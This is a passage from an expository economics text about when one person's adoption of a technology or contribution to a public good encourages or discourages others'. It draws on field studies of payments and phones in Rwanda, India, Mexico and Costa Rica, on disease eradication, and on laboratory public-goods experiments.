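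Games with positive feedback can converge quickly. In a number-guessing game, each player might try to guess two-thirds of the group's average guess, so players should guess higher when others do. Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games as models of financial markets*, observe that repeated games of this kind typically converge quickly, unlike the forecasting markets. One obvious difference is the strength of the feedback. Naive players would cover 99 per cent of the distance to equilibrium in 12 rounds at a slope of 2/3, but would need 95 rounds at a slope of 20/21. An asset-market experiment by Evans, Hommes and colleagues also suggests that strength matters. In their theory, feedback is weaker when traders forecast further ahead. Markets of short-horizon forecasters strayed from equilibrium for long periods, while those with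 even a modest share of long-horizon forecasters converged.

### One equilibrium or two

Yan Chen and Robert Gazzale reported an apparently opposite result in 2004. Using a game designed to deal with spillovers, they found that play converged better in supermodular and nearly supermodular versions than in versions far short of supermodularity. Strengthening the complementarity further did not significantly improve convergence.

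Fehr and Tyran compared a positive slope with an equally steep negative one, whereas Chen and Gazzale varied the degree of complementarity within a family of games. In a game far short of being supermodular, some incentives reinforce one another and others do not, so learners can keep adjusting to one another's moves. Such a game is not the mirror image of a supermodular one. Milgrom and Roberts's theorem on learning gives us reason to expect an advantage for supermodular games with a single equilibrium, but it sets no limit on how long the learning takes.

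The speed results are also compatible with Potters and Suetens's finding that players cooperated more with complements over 30 rounds. In their experiment, the players whom others partly followed were often cooperators. In Fehr and Tyran's experiment, they were people stuck on the old price, and following them cost everyone money.

Choosing the better of two equilibria is a separate task, and the weight players give to one another's expectations can help or hinder it. Fehr and Tyran describe another pricing game with complements, in which one stable equilibrium paid everyone more in real terms and another had higher prices and higher payoffs in money. Groups given payoff tables in real terms quickly reached the better equilibrium, while groups given tables in money terms moved slowly but steadily to the worse one.

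Most people could see through the money payoffs. When they played against computers programmed to respond rationally, almost all eventually learned to choose the better equilibrium. In the human groups, several players who understood the game set very low prices for a number of rounds to draw the others down. The others didn't have enough reason to follow, and these players gave up after the low prices had cost them a good deal.

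## Does one person's adoption always encourage the next?

Experimenters set the payoffs in a laboratory game, so they know whether one player's action encourages or discourages another's. Researchers who study real technologies see only who adopted and when, and must infer the payoffs from that.

### Why neighbours adopt together

People who know one another often adopt a technology at about the same time. They may be encouraging each other, but they also tend to have similar incomes, jobs and soil, so they might have adopted together without any influence. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), Manski showed how hard it is to tell these explanations apart and called the difficulty the reflection problem.

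Suppose that 60 per cent of households own a phone in village A and 20 per cent in village B (the figures are invented). A household's chance of owning one depends partly on local conditions, such as income and signal, and partly on the village's ownership rate r:

r = local conditions + β × r, which means r = local conditions/(1 − β).

If β is positive, owners encourage others to buy, and if it is negative, they discourage them. Three very different accounts fit both villages exactly:

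| | Local conditions in A | Local conditions in B |
|---|---|---|
| Owners encourage others (β = 0.5) | 30 | 10 |
| Owners have no effect (β = 0) | 60 | 20 |
| Owners discourage others (β = −0.5) | 90 | 30 |

Data from more villages would not settle the question. Perfect measurements of income and signal would not settle it either if everyone in a village shares them, because nobody knows in advance how strongly households respond to them. Manski also proved that a researcher who does not already know whose behaviour people look to cannot discover it from the behaviour itself. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski 2006) compares the problem to watching a person and a mirror image move together. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell which was moving the other.

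Researchers therefore look for something, such as a subsidy or a new job, that changes only some people's reasons to adopt, and check whether the others respond.

### Mobile phones in Rwanda

Phone records offer another way around the problem, because they show how much people value their connections. Björkegren's *The Adoption of Network Goods* (2013, revised and published in 2019) used 5.3 billion records from an operator with more than 88 per cent of the Rwandan market. Callers paid for each call, so the time they spent talking to a contact revealed the minimum value they placed on that contact. Adding up the values of the contacts already on the network at a given date gives the value of joining it then.

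The dates when people bought phones give a second estimate, since buyers had to weigh a growing network against falling handset prices. To separate the network's effect from shared circumstances, Björkegren used a government subsidy and the way Rwanda's hills block the signal in some places. The two estimates were consistent.

In 2008 the government subsidised phones for selected rural areas, equivalent to 8 per cent of the existing stock of phones (Björkegren and Karaca, 2020, *The Effect of Network Adoption Subsidies*). In Björkegren's simulations, the recipients' contacts accounted for more than 62 per cent of the programme's effect on the operator's revenue. The subsidy raised welfare by between 0.06 and 2 per cent. Without it, adoption was probably below the efficient level, since buyers ignore most of their phone's value to others, but the range is too wide to say how far below.

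The programme is a poor test of whether a temporary subsidy has a lasting effect on adoption. The price of the cheapest common handset fell from about $70 in 2005 to $20 in 2009, so some recipients would soon have bought a phone anyway, and the subsidy may mainly have brought their purchases forward.

### Electronic payments in India

India's cash shortage provides a much better test. On 8 November 2016, the government cancelled the two highest-value banknotes, which made up 86.4 per cent of the currency by value. New notes were slow to arrive, so cash was scarce for about two months, and the supply was back to normal by February. In *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023) followed shops that began accepting payments through a mobile wallet. A shop needed only a phone and a bank account to join, and small shops paid no fees.

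New notes reached the public through bank branches known as currency chests, and the shortage was worse in districts where banks with chests held a smaller share of deposits. That share had little to do with how keen local shops were on new technology. In a district one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage, the value of wallet payments rose by an extra 55 per cent and the number of shops using the wallet by an extra 20 per cent, a gap that remained after cash returned.

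Adoption could stay high even if shops did not encourage one another, because a shop that has gone to the trouble of joining may stay. Crouzet and colleagues therefore looked for two patterns that a one-off effort to join would not produce. If adoption encourages adoption, new shops should keep joining at a faster rate after the shortage ends, and the shortage should have a larger effect where the wallet already has users. They found that the harder-hit districts were still gaining more new shops in the spring of 2017, and that the increase in payments was at least 19 per cent smaller in a district 50 kilometres further from a city with many users.

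In their estimated model, adoption some months after the shock would have been 45 per cent lower, and falling, if shops had gained nothing from other shops' use of the wallet. They also simulated a shortage that was about half as severe and faded half as fast. It led to about 20 per cent more adoption in the long run, spread more evenly across districts, because places with few users had longer to reach their tipping point.

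Shops that had used the wallet before the shortage, and so had little left to learn, still doubled their number of transactions between October and May. This suggests that learning from other shops was not the only reason use grew. In a small online survey, 75 per cent of adopters said that use by the other side of the market (shops for customers, customers for shops) had mattered, and 44 per cent said the same of hearing about the wallet from friends and family. Learning may matter more elsewhere. Crouzet and colleagues report that it played a larger part in Rwanda, where van den Boogaart, Fafchamps and Söderbom studied transfers of phone credit in *Social networks and the diffusion of a new mobile money technology*.

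Crouzet and colleagues did not calculate the efficient level of adoption for the wallet. *Demographics and Technology Diffusion*, a more recent study of Indian merchants by Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues, concluded that too few accept mobile payments. It found that shops with younger customers had more reason to accept them, and used historical birth rates to separate the effect of age from other differences between districts.

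### Debit cards in Mexico

The Indian shortage hit shops and customers at the same time. In Mexico, the government gave debit cards to one group of customers, so researchers can trace the effect from customers to shops and back to customers. Between 2009 and 2012, about a million poor households got a card to access the cash benefits they already received, with the cards reaching some towns earlier than others. In a typical town, the share of households with a card rose from 36 to 54 per cent within a week.

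*Financial Technology Adoption* (Higgins 2022, published in 2024) compared these towns with ones still waiting for their cards. Two years after the cards arrived, 18 per cent more corner shops had a card terminal, and consumers outside the programme held 28 per cent more cards. The increase in these consumers' cards was no larger where people had closer social ties, so word of mouth is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It was larger where cash machines were scarce, and where households in the programme were less likely to shop at supermarkets, nearly all of which already took cards.

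The government gave households the cards suddenly and let them keep them. The effects grew over two years, but this does not show what would have happened if the government had taken the cards back.

Higgins also asked shop owners in similar towns outside the programme how much they thought a terminal would add to their profits. Only 11 to 16 per cent predicted a larger gain than shops in the programme towns had made. This suggests a coordination failure, since a terminal was worth much less to these owners than it would have been if more of their customers had cards. Some also seem to have underestimated how many new customers a terminal would bring even at the existing level of card ownership.

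But supermarket sales fell by about as much as the corner shops' sales rose, as richer shoppers switched to the corner shops. Part of what a shop gains from a terminal is another shop's loss, so the owners' missed profits overstate what the towns as a whole were missing.

### A payment app in Costa Rica

In 2015 Costa Rica's central bank launched SINPE Móvil, an app for sending money between individuals. By 2021 more than 60 per cent of adults were using it. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*, linked the app's records to data on people's families, neighbours and employers. About three-quarters of transactions in 2018 were between people connected in one of these ways.

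People choose their friends and, to some extent, their employers, so the reflection problem is serious here. To reduce it, Alvarez and colleagues followed workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and found new ones. Workers were about 3.5 points more likely to adopt within six months if the share of users among their colleagues was 10 percentage points higher at the new job than at the old one. Workers still had some say in where they went next, so the comparison is not as clean as random assignment. Alvarez and colleagues also studied how much existing users used the app. These people already knew the app existed, so their level of use cannot reflect learning about its existence.

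In their model, the benefit of having the app at any time is

x × (θ₀ + θ₁N),

where N is the share of people who have it and x is how useful it is to the person, which drifts up and down over time. Joining has a fixed cost. People with a high x join early, and the rest wait until N or their own x has risen. If x never changed, the model would produce a sudden jump in adoption instead of the gradual spread seen in the data.

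The study contains no temporary shock to the whole country, but its model has a critical mass. If the initial number of users is below it, there is an equilibrium in which nobody else ever joins. Every equilibrium has too little adoption, and when the model is fitted to the data, the best subsidy leads everyone to adopt. Alvarez and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their 2026 revision.

### Waiting for the neighbour's harvest

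Costa Ricans waited because the app was not yet useful enough. A farmer may instead put off trying a new seed because a neighbour's trial makes the farmer's own unnecessary.

Suppose that five farmers can plant a new seed this year, next year or both (the figures are again invented). The seed does well only with the right amount of fertiliser, which nobody knows. With the results of n earlier trials to go on, a farmer who plants it expects to gain 10.5 − 12/(1 + n) over the old seed. Everyone sees everyone's results. Planting this year, with no results to go on, loses 1.5 but makes next year's crop better:

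| Other farmers who try the seed this year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over both years from trying it this year | +3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Gain next year from planting it, after waiting | −1.5 | +4.5 | +6.5 | +7.5 |

The first row falls and the second rises. Trials in the same year are strategic substitutes, as metres of embankment are, but a trial this year encourages others to plant next year. In equilibrium, two farmers try the seed and three wait, and the group gains 29.5 in total. It would gain the most, 35, if all five tried it.

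Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found evidence of both effects in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (1995), which followed rural Indian households in the early years of the Green Revolution. Farmers hesitated to adopt the new high-yielding seeds because they did not know how to manage them. The seeds became more profitable as farmers and their neighbours gained experience with them. But farmers did not fully consider how much their trials benefited the village, and they tended to plant less of the new seed when their neighbours were able to plant more.

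In *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique* (2006), Oriana Bandiera and Imran Rasul studied farmers' decisions about whether to grow sunflower. A farmer was more likely to adopt the crop if a few friends and relatives had done so, but less likely if many had. Farmers who already knew more about the crop responded less to others' choices, as we would expect if farmers were learning from one another. Similarity between friends could easily explain why a few adopters encouraged adoption, but it would not normally explain why many discouraged it, so the 
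discouragement is stronger evidence of influence. When few others have adopted, one more adopter teaches a farmer enough to start, but when many have, the farmer can learn nearly everything by waiting another season.

The Malawian farmers described earlier, most of whom needed to hear from more than one person before adopting, were probably still on the rising part of this curve.

### Protection from other people's adoption

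Some technologies protect the neighbours as well as the user. A child who takes a deworming drug stops spreading worms to others, who get much of the benefit. The more children take it, the less each remaining family gains from treating its own.

Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel studied such a programme in Kenya in *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007). Schools joined in stages, in an order that did not depend on what parents wanted, so the number of a parent's friends with children in the early schools was largely a matter of luck. Each additional friend with a child in an early school made the parent's own child about 3 percentage points less likely to take the drug. Because the design avoids the reflection problem, this is strong evidence that one family's adoption can discourage another's.

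The deworming finding is weaker evidence that families were relying on other people's protection. Worms spread between children who live or go to school near each other, and these may not be the children of their parents' friends. Kremer and Miguel thought it more likely that parents had learned from their friends that the drug helped a child less than they had hoped, which would lower adoption whether or not the actions are substitutes. A small fee reduced take-up by about 80 per cent, which also suggests that families saw little private benefit.

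A mobile phone reporting platform in Uganda raises a similar difficulty, because one villager's message may bring an improvement that the rest enjoy without sending any. *Peer Effects and Externalities in Technology Adoption*, which mapped the social networks of 16 villages, found that people's contacts influenced whether they adopted the platform, but not in every network. Its model implies that innovations with large benefits for others can spread less easily through a network than, say, a farming practice that mainly benefits the farmer.

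### When a rival already has the machine

A cost-saving machine lets a firm undercut its competitors, and the advantage shrinks once they have it too. Suppose that two firms sell the same product, at a price of 12 minus their total output. Each unit costs 3 to make, or nothing with the machine. If each firm chooses the most profitable output given the other's, their yearly profits before paying for the machine are:

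| | Rival has no machine | Rival has the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has no machine | 9 | 4 |
| Firm has the machine | 25 | 16 |
| **Gain from the machine** | **16** | **12** |

If the machine costs 14 a year, only one firm buys it. If the price then falls below 12, the second firm buys one too. Jennifer Reinganum used this kind of reasoning in *On the Diffusion of New Technology* (1981) to show that identical firms, with the same size and knowledge, can adopt at different dates.

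Reinganum assumed that firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole objected in 1985 that firms that can change their plans will race to be first, and may adopt so early that the leader ends up no better off than the follower. This changes how long the first firm waits, but the gain from a machine still falls when a rival has one.

Competition can also produce too much adoption. In the example, the second machine is worth only 10.5 a year to the two firms and their customers together, because part of the buyer's gain is profit taken from the other firm. The buyer would still purchase it at a cost of 11, because it ignores the other firm's loss. The payment studies found too little adoption because adopters ignored benefits to others.

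### What decides the sign

Whether one person's adoption encourages the next depends partly on compatibility. A user of a payment app gains from another user only if money can pass between them. Brazil ensured this when it launched its instant payment system, Pix, in 2020. According to *Financial Technologies, Labor Markets, and Wage Inequality* (2026), the central bank required every large bank to take part, which covered more than 99 per cent of accounts, and made transfers free for individuals. By early 2024 more than 152 million people had registered.

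Mexico's CoDi, by contrast, has few users, mostly with high incomes. In *Drivers of Digital Payment Adoption*, Argente, Gonzalez Alvarez and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of Pix and SINPE Móvil to low costs, strong network effects, coordination among providers and early publicity. With only three systems to compare, it is hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

Banks also benefit when other banks use the same payment standard. *Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems* (2026) looked at when the world's largest banks joined SWIFT gpi, a service for international payments. The founding members were 29 per cent of the banks but had 39 per cent of the estimated influence over the others. Because of the reflection problem, this could mean that well-connected banks led and the rest followed, or just that well-connected banks had more payments to speed up.

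Like compatibility, a shared supplier gives people more reason to adopt when others do. A phone operator builds a tower where it expects enough subscribers, and the tower then serves everyone who calls there. Björkegren estimated that when the Rwandan government made the operator cover some unprofitable rural areas, over 65 per cent of consumers' gains went to people living elsewhere. In *Competition in network industries* (2022), Björkegren found that letting in a competitor earlier could have lowered prices and strengthened the incentive to build rural towers, even though each firm would have captured less of the benefit of a larger network.

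Free information, protection and competition can make one person's adoption discourage the next, and a single technology can have effects in both directions. For a Mexican corner shop, a customer's new card is a reason to get a terminal. A terminal in the shop next door gives local people another reason to carry a card, but it also lets that shop compete for those who do. If the shops with terminals share the card-carrying customers equally, another terminal makes each terminal more valuable only if it raises the number of those customers by a larger percentage than the number of terminals. A fifth terminal, for example, would have to increase the number of card-carrying customers by more than 25 per cent. That cannot happen on a street where most people already carry cards, so terminals that were complements when cards were rare can become substitutes once cards are common.

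## For which public goods do contributions reinforce one another?

Contributions to a public good can be complements or substitutes, as card terminals can on different streets, depending largely on how they combine. The river households' contributions offset one another when they raised a common embankment. When each household built its own stretch, their contributions reinforced one another because water came in over the lowest stretch.

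The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the second case in 1983 with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where each landowner builds a dyke along their own piece of coast. Brooks retells the story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* and gives a two-person version. Contributing costs an owner 1, and both owners get 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. An owner therefore gains 1 by contributing if the other does and loses 1 if the other doesn't. The game has three equilibria, in which both owners contribute, neither does, or each contributes with probability one half. Owners can't free ride, because an owner who builds nothing gets no protection.

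The level of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution. A convoy, for example, sails at the speed of its slowest ship. Best-shot goods are the opposite extreme. When several teams look for the same cure, only the best team's result counts.

Owners on the island may want dykes of different heights. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, show that every common height up to the lowest height any owner wants is an equilibrium, and that everyone prefers the highest equilibrium. If one owner wants four metres and another wants one, neither will build higher than one metre, even if the first would gladly pay for part of the second's dyke. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that even the best equilibrium is inefficient when owners do not know one another's costs.

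Brooks objects that an owner can build a wall around their own land. If two people each own half of a square island, each has a coast as long as two sides of the square. An owner who also builds an inland wall builds three side-lengths of wall instead of two and no longer depends on the neighbour. The neighbour can then use the inland wall for free. So a good is weakest-link only if people cannot protect themselves alone.

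### From the weakest link to the best shot

Adding up, the weakest link and the best shot are special cases of one formula. If n people contribute g₁, g₂ and so on, the amount of the good is

G = (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + … + gₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1, G is the sum of the contributions. G approaches the smallest contribution as ρ falls towards minus infinity, and the largest as ρ rises towards infinity. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because ρ fixes how easily one person's contribution can replace another's.

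If person 1 gives slightly more, the good grows by (G/g₁)^(1−ρ) per unit. When ρ is below 1, a larger G makes this amount larger, so person 2's gift makes person 1's more productive. But it also leaves everyone with more of the good, which usually makes a further unit less valuable. The table shows both effects for two contributors, when person 1 gives 4 and the good is worth 100 × ln G to each, so that every 1 per cent increase is worth about 1:

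| ρ | Growth in the good per extra unit from person 1, if person 2 gives 1 | If person 2 gives 9 | Value of that growth to person 1, if person 2 gives 1 | If person 2 gives 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 5.0 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 23.5 | 4.1 |

At ρ = 0.5 each gift makes the other more productive, but the gifts are still strategic substitutes because the marginal value of the good falls faster than productivity rises. When person 2's gift raises G by 1 per cent, person 1's next unit produces (1 − ρ) per cent more of the good. If each extra unit of the good is then worth η per cent less, the gifts are strategic complements only if ρ is below 1 − η. Here η is 1, so ρ must be negative. Cornes and Hartley similarly find that a negative ρ weakens crowding out, and that a low enough ρ reverses it.

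Reinforcement doesn't necessarily lead people to give more. In the earlier example, two donors each have 12, and each donor's payoff is their private spending multiplied by the public good. If one donor's gift rises from 1 to 9, the other's best response falls from 5.5 to 1.5 when ρ is 1, but rises from 2.6 to 4.7 when ρ is −1. In both cases each donor gives 4 in equilibrium, although 6 each would be best for the pair. With ten donors, each gives only 1.1, and 6 is still best. With these payoffs, the equilibrium and optimal gifts are the same for every ρ below 1, except that when ρ is negative it is also possible that nobody gives.

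Giving 6 is an equilibrium only when the good is exactly weakest-link, because a donor who then cuts back by one unit reduces the good by a full unit. If the good is only close to weakest-link, the other contributions make up for most of the cut, and in a group of ten the good falls by only about a tenth of a unit. Cornes and Hartley prove that the equilibrium for a good close to weakest-link is worse than the best equilibrium for an exact weakest-link good, and gets worse as the group grows.

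At the best-shot end, one person contributes and the rest free-ride, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Cornes and Hartley show that a gift of money can determine who contributes. Suppose two people have 8 each, with the same kind of payoff as the donors. In equilibrium, one contributes 4 and gets a payoff of 16, while the other gets 32. If the expected contributor instead hands 4 to the other person, the recipient has 12 and becomes the only possible contributor. The recipient then contributes 6, which raises the expected contributor's payoff to 24 and the recipient's to 36.

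Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in the laboratory. They expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their results strongly supported this when people moved in sequence. Moving in sequence probably reduced free riding under the weakest-link rule, because someone who sees a high contribution gains by matching it. In the minimum-effort experiments, where people chose simultaneously, large groups fell to the lowest effort.

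### The last countries with a disease

Suppose one infected person would infect R₀ others in a population without immunity. The disease dies out once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune. For polio R₀ is about 6, so the critical share is about 83 per cent. Barrett points out in *Global Disease Eradication* that the world eradicates a disease only if every country reaches this share, which makes eradication a weakest-link good.

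Vaccination that falls short of elimination is a strategic substitute in Barrett's model, because a country imports fewer infections when others vaccinate more. Elimination can be a strategic complement, because once every other country has eliminated the disease, the last one can end it for good and stop vaccinating. The model can therefore have two equilibria, one in which every country keeps the disease at a low level and one in which they eradicate it.

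But the second equilibrium doesn't always exist, even when eradication is worthwhile for the world. Suppose (with invented figures) that eradication is worth 10 to each of ten countries, and that the last country would have to spend 25 to complete it. The world would gain 75, but the last country would lose 15. Barrett adds that the other countries' success also protects the last one, which gives it even less reason to act. Somebody has to pay it or compel it to act. If the other nine pay, at least two must share the missing 15, because each gains only 10 from eradication.

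Smallpox eradication should have been easier to fund. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts its benefits at more than 400 times its cost, while the earlier paper put them at about 90 times. At the higher figure, a country that received only 1 per cent of the benefits would have gained even if it had paid the whole cost. Some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help, yet all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the programme's first seven years. The last natural case occurred in 1977, according to *Challenges to global measles eradication*.

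Polio has proved harder. The World Health Assembly resolved in 1988 to eradicate it by 2000, according to *Polio health economics*. The *Polio Global update* (2026) gives 6 cases of wild polio worldwide in 2021, 30 in 2022, 12 in 2023, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Only Afghanistan and Pakistan still have continuous transmission. According to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), Afghanistan had 42 cases in 2026 by late October, twice its total for 2025, and its health authorities blamed the mass return of refugees from Pakistan.

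However, weak incentives may not be the main obstacle. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026) describes four nationwide campaigns that year, which reached more than 45 million children, so the government doesn't appear to be relying on its neighbours. Five of the six cases were in one province, and officials asked for help in countering misinformation. The weakest link may be a country that tries hard but can't reach everyone.

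### When three out of five must pay

Some goods need a minimum number of contributors. Suppose five neighbours want a water pump worth 10 to each of them. They get it if at least three pay 3 each. Nobody gets a refund if too few pay, and extra payments buy nothing.

| Other neighbours who pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from paying | −3 | −3 | +7 | −3 | −3 |

The second payment by others makes mine worthwhile, and the third makes it useless. As with the Indian farmers' capacitors, payments are complements up to the threshold and substitutes beyond it. The game's equilibria are:

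- Nobody pays, and everyone gets 0.
- Exactly three people pay. There are ten ways to choose them, and each gives the group a total of 41, the most it can get.
- Everyone pays with probability 0.34. They get the pump 22 per cent of the time, and each person's average payoff is 1.1.
- Everyone pays with probability 0.66. They get the pump 78 per cent of the time, and the average payoff is 5.9.
- Some people randomise while others pay, or hold back, for certain.

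If the other four people each pay with probability p, the chance that exactly two of them pay is 6p²(1 − p)². A person is indifferent when this chance equals the cost divided by the benefit, 3/10, which happens when p is about 0.34 or 0.66. Raising p makes a person's payment more likely to be decisive when p is below one half, and less likely when p is above it. So 0.34 is a tipping point, where a slight increase in people's willingness to pay gives each of them more reason to pay. At 0.66, the same increase gives each of them a reason not to pay.

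These two equilibria disappear if paying costs 4, because a player's chance of being decisive never exceeds 37.5 per cent. The ten equilibria with three payers remain, as does the one in which nobody pays.

A group can therefore fail by never getting started or by disagreeing over who may stay out. The Indian farmers mostly avoided the first problem but not the second.

### Experiments with complementary contributions

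Fenig, Gallipoli and Halevy (2015), in *Complementarity in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, used the constant-elasticity formula to vary how strongly contributions reinforce one another. Their 128 students at the University of British Columbia played 20 rounds in groups of four, with new groups every round. Each student had 20 tokens and earned one for each token kept, plus 0.4 × G. When the other three all give the same amount, a student's best response is a fixed multiple of it, up to the limit of 20:

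| ρ | Best response as a multiple of the others' gifts | Equilibrium contributions | Average contribution over time | What students expected of others from round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Fell | 3.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.27 | 0 | Fell | 4.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.54 | 0 | Roughly steady | 6.8 |
| 0.58 | 1.33 | 0 or 20 | Rose | 15.4 |
| 0.54 | 2.26 | 0 or 20 | Rose | 13.8 |

The expectations come from students' guesses about the rest of their group, which they typed into a payoff calculator. Contributions rose as predicted only in games where the reinforcement was strong enough to make full giving an equilibrium. In those games, two-thirds of contributions were consistent with best responses to recent play, and most of the others were too low. In the games at 0.65 and 0.70, more than half were too high.

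Lowering ρ also made contributions more productive, so part of the rise in contributions may reflect the larger gain from cooperating. If everyone gives everything, each student earns 32 tokens at ρ = 1 and 104 at ρ = 0.54, compared with 20 if nobody gives. Fenig and colleagues adjusted the exchange rate to keep money earnings similar, but at the lower ρ full cooperation still paid far more relative to keeping everything.

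In *Cooperation and Strategic Complementarity*, Lappalainen (2018) compared two games with the same reward for full cooperation. The return on a player's contribution grew with the others' contributions in one game but not in the other. Eighty people in Turku played in groups of five for 20 rounds and then in pairs for another 20. Each had 10 tokens. With five players, both games had an equilibrium in which each player contributed 2 tokens, and both paid everyone 150 if all players contributed everything.

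| | Complements | No interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of five: equilibrium | 2 | 2 |
| Groups of five: average contribution | 6.43 | 3.26 |
| Pairs: equilibrium | 0.62 | 2 |
| Pairs: average contribution | 1.19 | 2.86 |

Groups of five gave almost twice as much when contributions were complements, and they did not give less towards the end. In pairs, where only one other contribution could reinforce a player's own, this advantage disappeared, as theory predicts.

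The comparison game had no interaction, so the experiment does not compare complements with substitutes. The temptation to defect was also much larger in that game, where a player could gain 64 by cutting back when the other four gave everything, compared with only 4 in the game with complements.

Even so, complementarity can explain most of the gap without making anyone more generous. With complements, a player's best response is 0.5 + 0.75 × the others' average, which is 5.3 when that average is 6.43. People therefore gave about 1.1 tokens more than the amount that would have maximized their earnings, compared with 1.3 more without interaction. If everyone gives one token more than their best response, the average rises by one token without interaction and by 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 tokens with complements.

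### Giving because others give

Contributions can also reinforce each other because people like to do their share. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) introduced a method for measuring how people's giving depends on what others give. In their experiment, about half the participants gave more when others did, while about 30 per cent gave nothing. Fallucchi and colleagues report that in six studies using this method, with 551 participants, 39 per cent matched the others' average almost exactly.

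In their own experiment, Fallucchi and colleagues found that most people who matched others' contributions in the standard game did the same in other games only when it raised the group's earnings. Otherwise they chose the contribution that earned them the most, so they were not simply copying.

Such preferences can change which outcomes are equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cooperating costs a player 2 and gives the other player 3. Suppose that a player who takes advantage of a cooperator feels bad enough to cancel the 3 gained. Cooperating is then better by 1 if the other player cooperates and worse by 2 if the other refuses. Both cooperating and both refusing are now equilibria, and a player should cooperate if the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so.

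Amartya Sen called this an assurance problem in 1967 and distinguished it from the case in which people don't contribute no matter what others do. Carlisle Ford Runge argued in 1984 that many supposed free-rider problems are assurance problems, so people may need confidence in one another more than they need compulsion.

However, contributions decline when people play the standard game repeatedly, and Fenig and colleagues observed this again at ρ = 1. Conditional givers alone don't prevent the decline. Suppose nine people in ten match the last round's average and one in ten gives nothing. Each round's average is then 90 per cent of the one before, so an average of 10 tokens in the first round falls to 1.4 by the twentieth.

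Contributions can decline even without free riders. If half the people match the previous round's average and the other half give half of it, as many conditional givers do, each round's average is 75 per cent of the last. An average of 10 tokens in the first round then falls to 0.75 by the tenth. If everybody matched the average exactly, contributions would stay where they started, but nothing would raise them after a bad round.

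Contributions fade unless people on average give at least as much as they have seen others give, or some people give regardless of what others do. Complementary production makes this level of giving easier to reach. At ρ = 1, someone who cares only about money has no reason to contribute, so all giving must come from generosity. At ρ = 0.65, the same person will already give about half of what the others give.

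## Can a public good be supplied by agreeing on a technology?

Governments negotiating an environmental treaty have some say over how their contributions combine, though they can't choose physical facts such as the shape of a coastline or the biology of a virus. If they agree on how much each country may pollute, every country is still tempted to let the others cut back. They could instead agree on a cleaner technology that is more worthwhile for each country to use when others use it too. Countries supplying the public good would then have the same kind of incentives as the river households using their messaging system.

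### Two games with one difference

Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, let groups of five students in Magdeburg choose between two games of this kind. In both, each player starts a round with 5 tokens and decides whether to contribute at a cost of 5. In the prisoner's dilemma, each contribution gives 2 tokens to everybody. In the tipping game, it gives 2 tokens only to those who contribute. Some groups had a costlier tipping game, in which contributing cost 7. The payoffs were:

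| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: do not | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Tipping game: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Tipping game: do not | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Costlier tipping game: contribute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Costlier tipping game: do not | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, as in other linear public good games, contributing always lowers a player's own payoff, here by 3. In the tipping game, contributing raises the player's payoff once two others contribute, and in the costlier version once three others do.

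Contributors earn the same in the first tipping game as in the prisoner's dilemma. The complementarity comes only from excluding non-contributors from the benefit. If non-contributors receive α tokens from each contributor, while contributors receive 2, then each additional contributor raises another player's gain from contributing by 2 − α. Partial exclusion can be enough, because everyone contributing is an equilibrium if non-contributors miss at least 0.75 of each 2 tokens, or 1.25 in the costlier version.

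A benefit that only contributors receive is not a public good in the usual sense, and no treaty can reserve a stable climate for its members. But the payoffs would be the same if, for each contributor, non-contributors received the 2 tokens and lost 2 in some other way, for example in trade. The tipping game can therefore describe a real treaty, as long as non-contributors are excluded from some benefit other than the public good.

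### The groups that never switched

Each group voted four times on which game to play, with a simple majority deciding, and played five rounds after each vote. Everyone saw how the others had voted. Each version of the tipping game had 20 groups.

When the tipping game and the prisoner's dilemma had the same best payoff, 10 each, 57 per cent of students voted for the tipping game at the start. Eleven groups played it from the first vote, and the other nine switched to it at the second. No group went back, and almost everyone contributed.

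The costlier tipping game could pay at most 8 each, and only 11 per cent of the first votes went to it. (A footnote in the working paper gives 14 per cent, but its table of voters fits the lower figure.) Groups then moved slowly:

| Vote | Groups choosing the costlier tipping game | Their average payoff | Average payoff of groups in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 20 | – | 7.0 |
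| Second | 2 of 20 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
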